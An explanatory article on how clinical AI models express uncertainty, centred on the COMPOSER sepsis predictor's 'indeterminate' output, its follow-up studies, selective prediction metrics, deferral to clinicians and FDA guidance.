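Showing where a model's uncertainty comes from can help patients only if it changes what someone does. COMPOSER predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early antibiotics can save lives, but nurses who get too many false alarms may start to ignore them. To reduce false alarms, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, made COMPOSER respond automatically to one kind of uncertainty. When a patient's data look unfamiliar, it returns "indeterminate" instead of a risk.

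### How COMPOSER decides whether to predict

COMPOSER runs every hour on a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and basic details such as age. It has three modules:

1. **Preparing the data.** A weighting layer reduces the influence of old measurements, and a small network compresses the result into a set of features.
2. **Checking for familiarity.** A conformal test compares the features with two reference sets from the training data, one from septic hours and one from non-septic hours. If the patient is unusual compared with both sets (a p-value of 0.05 or less for each), the result is "indeterminate".
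3. **Predicting sepsis.** Another network estimates the risk for patients who pass the check.

The weighting layer multiplies each measurement by 2 / (1 + e^(α²δ/24)), where δ is the measurement's age in hours and α is a value learned for that type of measurement. With α = 1, the weight is 1 for a new result, 0.54 after a day and 0.24 after two days. Zero represents the average patient on this scale, so an abnormal result moves closer to average as it ages. The layer accounts for the age of a result without letting the network learn directly from how often staff order tests, which differs between hospitals.

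Shashikumar and colleagues chose the reference sets by limiting how much data could be missing and how wrong the model could be, and they picked the limits that worked best for finding sepsis. The sets are therefore not random samples of past patients, so the usual guarantee of a conformal test, that it flags at most 5% of familiar patients, doesn't apply. Besides distribution shift, "indeterminate" can mean that the record has too many gaps or that the patient resembles those for whom the model made large errors.

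### How much did rejection contribute?

The 2021 study covered 515,720 patients in intensive care units and emergency departments at two US health systems. The researchers trained COMPOSER at one system and tested it at both. The table compares COMPOSER with a plain neural network at the external hospital.

| | Intensive care: plain network | Intensive care: COMPOSER | Emergency: plain network | Emergency: COMPOSER |
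|---|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.296 | 0.043 | 0.172 | 0.038 |
| AUROC | 0.910 | 0.925 | 0.910 | 0.938 |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 23.0% | 24.3% | 13.0% | 13.4% |

False alarms fell by about 85% in intensive care and 78% in the emergency department. In a 20-bed intensive care unit, that would mean fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six.

COMPOSER rejected non-septic hours more often than septic ones. Across the intensive care groups, it rejected 24.6% to 27.8% of non-septic hours and 12.4% to 13.9% of septic ones. In the emergency departments, it rejected 13.6% to 16.1% of non-septic hours and 6.5% to 9.9% of septic ones. A median of only 1.1% of patients with sepsis had all their septic hours rejected, which left no chance of an alarm.

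However, the plain network also lacked the weighting layer and the rest of COMPOSER's design, so the whole improvement can't be attributed to rejection. Rejecting a quarter of non-septic hours at random would remove only about a quarter of the false alarms. The conformal test probably removed a larger share, but none of the three comparison models was COMPOSER with only the rejection step removed.

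The plain network's results are also hard to reconcile with each other. About 3% of hours in the external intensive care group were septic. Even if the network had raised a correct alarm in every one of them, only about 9% of its alarms would have been correct, given its 0.296 false alarms per patient-hour. The study reports 23.0%. It may have counted alarms differently for the two measures, so the exact size of the reduction is uncertain.

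Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how a clinician should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low-risk one. They suggest dividing indeterminate cases by risk score and by how much data is missing, so that many missing values could prompt a recommendation to order more tests. They also propose tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases and updating the model if that share rises, which would extend the check from single patients to the whole hospital.

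### Did the alert save lives?

COMPOSER went live in two emergency departments at UC San Diego Health in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) compared 5,065 patients with sepsis from the 705 days before the launch with 1,152 from the 145 days after it. If a patient's risk was above a threshold, an alert appeared when a nurse opened the chart. Each nurse received fewer than two alerts a month, and nurses replied to more than half of the alerts that they would notify a doctor immediately.

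The researchers used a statistical model of earlier trends to estimate what would have happened without the alert. It adjusted for season, age, other illnesses, COVID-19 and how busy the departments were.

| | Before the alert | Expected without the alert | Observed with the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Patients who received the full set of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |
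| Average change in organ failure score over 72 hours | 3.71 | 3.71 | 3.56 |

The often-quoted 17% fall in mortality compares the observed rate of 9.5% with an adjusted expected rate of 11.4%. The difference is about 22 deaths among 1,152 patients, and the 95% interval for the absolute reduction runs from 0.3 to 3.5 percentage points. Compared with the actual rate before the launch, mortality fell by only 0.8 points, or about nine deaths, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment. Some adjustment is reasonable because the alert period ran from December to April, and sepsis tends to have worse outcomes in winter.

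This was a before-and-after study without random assignment. Both departments used the alert, so there was no comparison group from the same months to show whether something else had changed. The launch also came with training and regular feedback for nurses. Kwong, Nickel and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, add that staff may have behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching. Mortality fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. Boussina and colleagues did not examine harm to patients without sepsis, some of whom may have received unnecessary antibiotics.

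Even if the alert did save lives, the study can't show that the "indeterminate" result helped, because every patient had the same version of COMPOSER. Other sepsis alerts have had promising results without such a step. Boussina and colleagues cite a randomised trial of 142 patients in which an earlier algorithm reduced deaths, and according to the 2021 paper no sepsis algorithm at that time had a built-in check for outliers. The review *Progress in sepsis prediction models* concludes that trials showing better patient outcomes remain scarce.

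### Different responses to ambiguous and unfamiliar patients

The 2025 successor, COMPOSER-LLM, gives ambiguous cases a response of their own. Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025), in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, kept the conformal test for unfamiliar patients and added a second look for patients with middling scores:

1. A score above 0.75 triggers an alert straight away.
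2. For a score between 0.5 and 0.75, a language model searches the patient's notes for signs such as fever, low blood pressure or a positive blood culture. It checks for each sign three times and keeps the majority answer.
3. A calculator uses Bayes' rule to rank 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and illnesses that resemble it, such as heart failure and pancreatitis.
4. The system raises an alert if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has found a suspicion of bacterial infection.

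The system therefore requests more information about an ambiguous patient and makes no prediction for an unfamiliar one. These responses are close to what the theory recommends for data noise and distribution shift. But the system only separates unfamiliarity from the other two kinds of uncertainty. Its score comes from a single network, so a score of 0.6 may reflect either data noise or model ignorance.

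Shashikumar and colleagues ran the system on live data from May 1 to June 15, 2024. The test covered 754 emergency visits, 139 of them by patients with sepsis. The false alarm counts in the last row are calculated from the rates above them.

| | COMPOSER alone | With the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Share of alarms that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |
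| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.034 | 0.0086 |
| Approximate number of false alarms | 294 | 71 |

Detecting the same share of patients with a quarter of the false alarms would be a large improvement, but the study's method of counting alarms exaggerates the reduction. The system raises an alert when sepsis ranks among the top five conditions. The study counted any such alert as a success for patients with sepsis, but counted a false alarm for patients without sepsis only if sepsis ranked first. A patient with pancreatitis for whom sepsis ranked third could therefore trigger an alert that wasn't counted as a false alarm.

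Two of the researchers reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time. Many of these alerts might have been useful, although the reviewers were judging their own system.

How the system used the notes also mattered. It detected only 34.4% of cases in an earlier set of patients when the language model was asked directly whether the patient had sepsis, compared with 72.1% when it used the ranked list. The model was Mixtral 8x7B, which is much weaker than those available in late 2026, so a newer one might do better at either task.

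Nurses never saw the alerts in this silent test, so it provides no evidence about treatment or survival. It also included only patients with at least one score above 0.5, so the share of correct alarms may not be comparable with figures from other sepsis systems.

### Selective prediction

COMPOSER's "indeterminate" output is an example of selective prediction, in which a model withholds its answer on uncertain cases and passes them to a person. The developer ranks patients by an uncertainty score and sets a threshold for withholding predictions. *Coverage* is the share of patients who still get a prediction, and an accuracy-coverage curve shows how accurate those predictions are at each threshold.

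Suppose a model classifies 1,000 patients and is right about 850.

| Coverage | Patients with a prediction | Correct predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 850 | 85% |
| 80% | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| 50% | 500 | 475 | 95% |

If the uncertainty score were useless, accuracy would stay near 85% at every level of coverage. The faster accuracy rises as coverage falls, the better the score identifies the model's mistakes.

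The curve doesn't show what happens to the patients the model defers. Deferral improves overall accuracy only if clinicians do better on those patients than the model would have. At 80% coverage, the model defers 200 patients, and it would have been right about 130 of them. If clinicians are right about 160, the total number of correct judgments rises from 850 to 880. If the cases are so difficult that clinicians are right about only 120, the total falls to 840.

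*Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (Lechuga López, Rudner and Shamout, 2026) tested selective prediction on intensive care patients. Its method, MedCertAIn, predicts death in hospital from a chest X-ray and the first 48 hours of records. Training also uses examples on which the model's predictions should be uncertain. Some are corrupted, such as a record with its time order reversed or an X-ray with inverted colours. Others are real pairs in which the record and the X-ray seem to match poorly.

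MedCertAIn ranks patients only by total entropy, which doesn't separate data noise from model ignorance. The researchers withheld varying shares of the predictions, from 0% to 99%, calculated the AUROC for the remaining patients each time, and averaged the results to get what they call the selective AUROC.

| Method | AUROC, all patients | Selective AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.819 | 0.659 |
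| Deep ensemble | 0.819 | 0.657 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.822 | 0.681 |
| Bayesian network without the special examples | 0.820 | 0.711 |
| MedCertAIn | 0.835 | 0.857 |

The corrupted examples produced most of the gain. The selective AUROC was still 0.841 without the mismatched pairs, but only 0.749 with the mismatched pairs alone. The ensemble did no better than a single network, even though its total entropy includes disagreement among its members.

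Withholding uncertain predictions made the single network's AUROC much worse. This can happen even when the uncertainty score works well. Suppose 900 patients have a 2% risk of death and 100 have a 40% risk, and a model predicts both risks correctly. Its AUROC is 0.81. The 100 high-risk patients have the highest entropy, so the model defers them first. The remaining patients all have the same predicted risk, so the AUROC drops to 0.5. But a prediction of survival is right for 98% of the remaining patients, compared with 94% of the full group.

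Selective AUROC therefore rewards a model for staying confident about some of the patients who will die, which may be useful but isn't the same as finding mistakes. The improvement from 0.659 to 0.857 shows that MedCertAIn is much better at ranking the patients it keeps, but not how much deferral would reduce wrong decisions. Lechuga López and colleagues also caution that better selective prediction did not always come with better calibration.

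### Have separate scores chosen better cases than one total?

If a model's probabilities are accurate, total uncertainty is enough to find the predictions most likely to be wrong. A yes/no prediction at 50% will be wrong half the time, whether the uncertainty comes from noise or ignorance. Separate scores can improve deferral only because a review's value also depends on what the reviewer can add.

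Suppose a model gives each of 200 patients a 50% risk. Half of them have blurred scans, and the other half have a clear sign of a disease that was rare in the training data. The model is correct for half of each group. A specialist would be correct for 55% of the blurred scans and 85% of the rare cases, but has time for only 100 patients.

| How the hospital chooses 100 patients for review | Rare cases among them | Correct decisions for all 200 patients |
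|---|---|---|
| No review | – | 100 |
| By total uncertainty (all tied, so at random) | 50 | 120 |
| By a weak epistemic score | 60 | 123 |
| By a perfect epistemic score | 100 | 135 |

Perfect separation leads to 15 more correct decisions than the total score, but weak separation leads to only three more. Entangled scores could therefore lose most of the benefit in practice. The full benefit also depends on offering new scans to patients with blurred ones.

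*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) comes closer to testing an epistemic score in use. The study trained a network on successive three-month batches of Mexican COVID-19 data and measured epistemic uncertainty (model ignorance) with Monte Carlo dropout. It flagged patients whose score was above the 95th percentile of the training scores. The flagged group contained most of the errors, and the network's performance on the other patients hardly changed as the epidemic evolved.

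This supports using the score as an alarm, but to show that the separation itself helps, a study would have to compare the score with a ranking of the same patients by total entropy. The share of patients flagged also matters, because flagging 60% of patients at random would catch about 60% of the errors.

Earlier results give no clear answer either. Khalin and colleagues improved selective prediction on medical images, but they estimated the two scores separately and then added them. Toure and Stephens compared their scores for dangerous diagnoses with mutual information, which is already an epistemic score. In the decision curves for radiation pneumonitis, patients were excluded by total uncertainty. Separate scores have helped to choose training data and detect some distribution shifts, but there is no good evidence that they improve the choice of patients for clinicians to review.

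### Which patients does a model defer more often?

A single threshold on total entropy can defer some groups of patients far more often than others. Total entropy is above 0.72 bits whenever the predicted risk is between 20% and 80%. If 30% of older patients and 10% of younger ones fall in that range, a threshold of 0.72 bits defers older patients three times as often. This would benefit older patients if a senior doctor promptly reviewed deferred cases, but could harm them if those cases went to the end of a queue.

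Lechuga López and colleagues report that MedCertAIn's selective AUROC was 0.863 for patients over 60 but only 0.723 for those aged 18 to 45. It was similar for both sexes, at 0.832 for men and 0.842 for women. Selective AUROC measures how well the model ranks the patients it keeps, so it can't show how many patients the model defers from each group. The researchers say that consistent improvement across groups does not establish fairness.

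COMPOSER could create a different inequality, because its reference sets limit how much data can be missing. If staff order fewer tests for some patients, the system may return "indeterminate" for them more often. Those patients would be less likely to trigger an alert, since alerts require a risk above the threshold.

If a model often defers on patients from a particular group, separate scores could help a hospital find out whether that group needs better measurements or more records in the training data, but only if the scores are reliable within that group.

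### What happens when clinicians see the uncertainty?

Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, recommend that developers decide how a system will respond to each kind of uncertainty before clinicians start testing it. They suggest further evaluation for patients with noisy data and no prediction when model ignorance is too high. They also recommend choosing the threshold with clinicians. They did not test whether this proposed design improves decisions.

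In interviews, clinicians regarded a certainty score as a kind of explanation. But a single score doesn't show why a prediction is uncertain, so clinicians could still mistake a gap in the training data for a difficult case.

The 2021 COMPOSER paper also cites an experiment in which a message about unusual cases helped people notice and correct a model's mistakes. This suggests a plain warning can be useful even without a detailed breakdown of the uncertainty. A direct test of separation would randomly assign clinicians to see no uncertainty score, one total score or separate scores, and compare their decisions on the same patients. It should also measure how long they took, since two extra numbers could slow them down without changing their decisions.

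### What do regulators ask for?

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, draft guidance for makers of AI-enabled medical devices. Its recommendations are not legally binding. The guidance includes an example of a model card, a short summary of how a model works and how well it performs.

According to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a law firm's summary of the draft, a device's labelling should describe its known limitations, its performance, how the maker will monitor it, and any metrics or visualisations that put the model's output in context. A confidence score could provide that context, but the summary's list of labelling topics doesn't include separate scores for noise, ignorance and unfamiliarity.

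The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. FDA had put finishing it on the lower-priority B-list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that it is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

Rules for updating models are more developed. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is final guidance on plans that describe in advance how a maker will modify an AI device. The San Diego hospitals had such a plan for COMPOSER, which called for retraining if its performance fell below set limits. A rising share of indeterminate patients could trigger retraining earlier, because the hospital can count them before confirming who had sepsis.

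Systems like COMPOSER-LLM raise further questions because a language model produces part of their output. In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on risk assessment, testing before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). Taylor reports that the agency also plans to draft guidance on generative AI during fiscal 2027.
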